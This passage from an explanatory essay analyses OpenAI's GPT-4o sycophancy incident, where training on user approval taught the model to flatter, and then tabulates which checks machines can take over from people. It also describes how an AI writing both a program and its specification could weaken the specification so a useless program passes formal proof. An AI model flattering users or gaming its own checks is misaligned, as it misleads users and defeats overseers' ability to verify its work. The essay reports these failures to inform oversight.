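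The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on people's immediate approval. If people like being flattered, a model trained on their approval will learn to flatter them, and the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval. A bigger trial would only have made the result look more certain. The expert testers were more useful because they judged whether the model behaved as it should.

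User feedback had some value. It was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the two days after the release, when it realised that something was wrong. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Flattery may do less well when people are asked how they feel about a chatbot after a month than when they are asked whether they liked its last answer.

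This is one company's explanation of its own mistake, and OpenAI presents the causes as an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't say how many answers were flattering or how much the thumbs data contributed. The laboratory experiments by Wen and colleagues are better evidence that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing. OpenAI's case shows that this kind of failure can get through a large company's release process and reach a product with 500 million weekly users.

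Besides restoring the earlier version, OpenAI said it was adding tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most of these changes bring in different judges or ask them different questions, but people still make the final decision.

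### Which checks can move to a machine

A machine can take over a check when people can write down beforehand exactly what counts as correct. Their judgement then goes into this specification, which is usually much shorter than the work being checked and which many people can examine before any prover is involved.

| Task | A machine can check | People still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with established definitions | Every step of the proof | A short statement |
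| Theorem with thousands of lines of new definitions | Every step of the proof | Whether the definitions mean what they should |
| Conference schedule | Every requirement, against the records | Whether the requirements and records are right |
| Sorting program | A formal proof that it meets its specification | Whether the specification is complete |
| Research paper | Calculations and formal proofs | Whether the result is worth publishing |
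| Legal contract | Cross-references and defined terms | Whether each clause is acceptable |
| A chatbot's manner | Performance on fixed tests | Whether it is helping or flattering |

In the first four rows, a mistake in the specification can defeat the purpose of the verification. If the specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. An AI system that writes both the program and the specification can leave out that second condition, by accident or on purpose, and the formal proof will still be valid. This is why it mattered that the statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib and not from the prover.

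For the last three tasks, the machine does only part of the work. Nobody has a formal definition of an acceptable clause or a helpful answer. A model trained to imitate people's verdicts would also copy any weakness they have for flattery.
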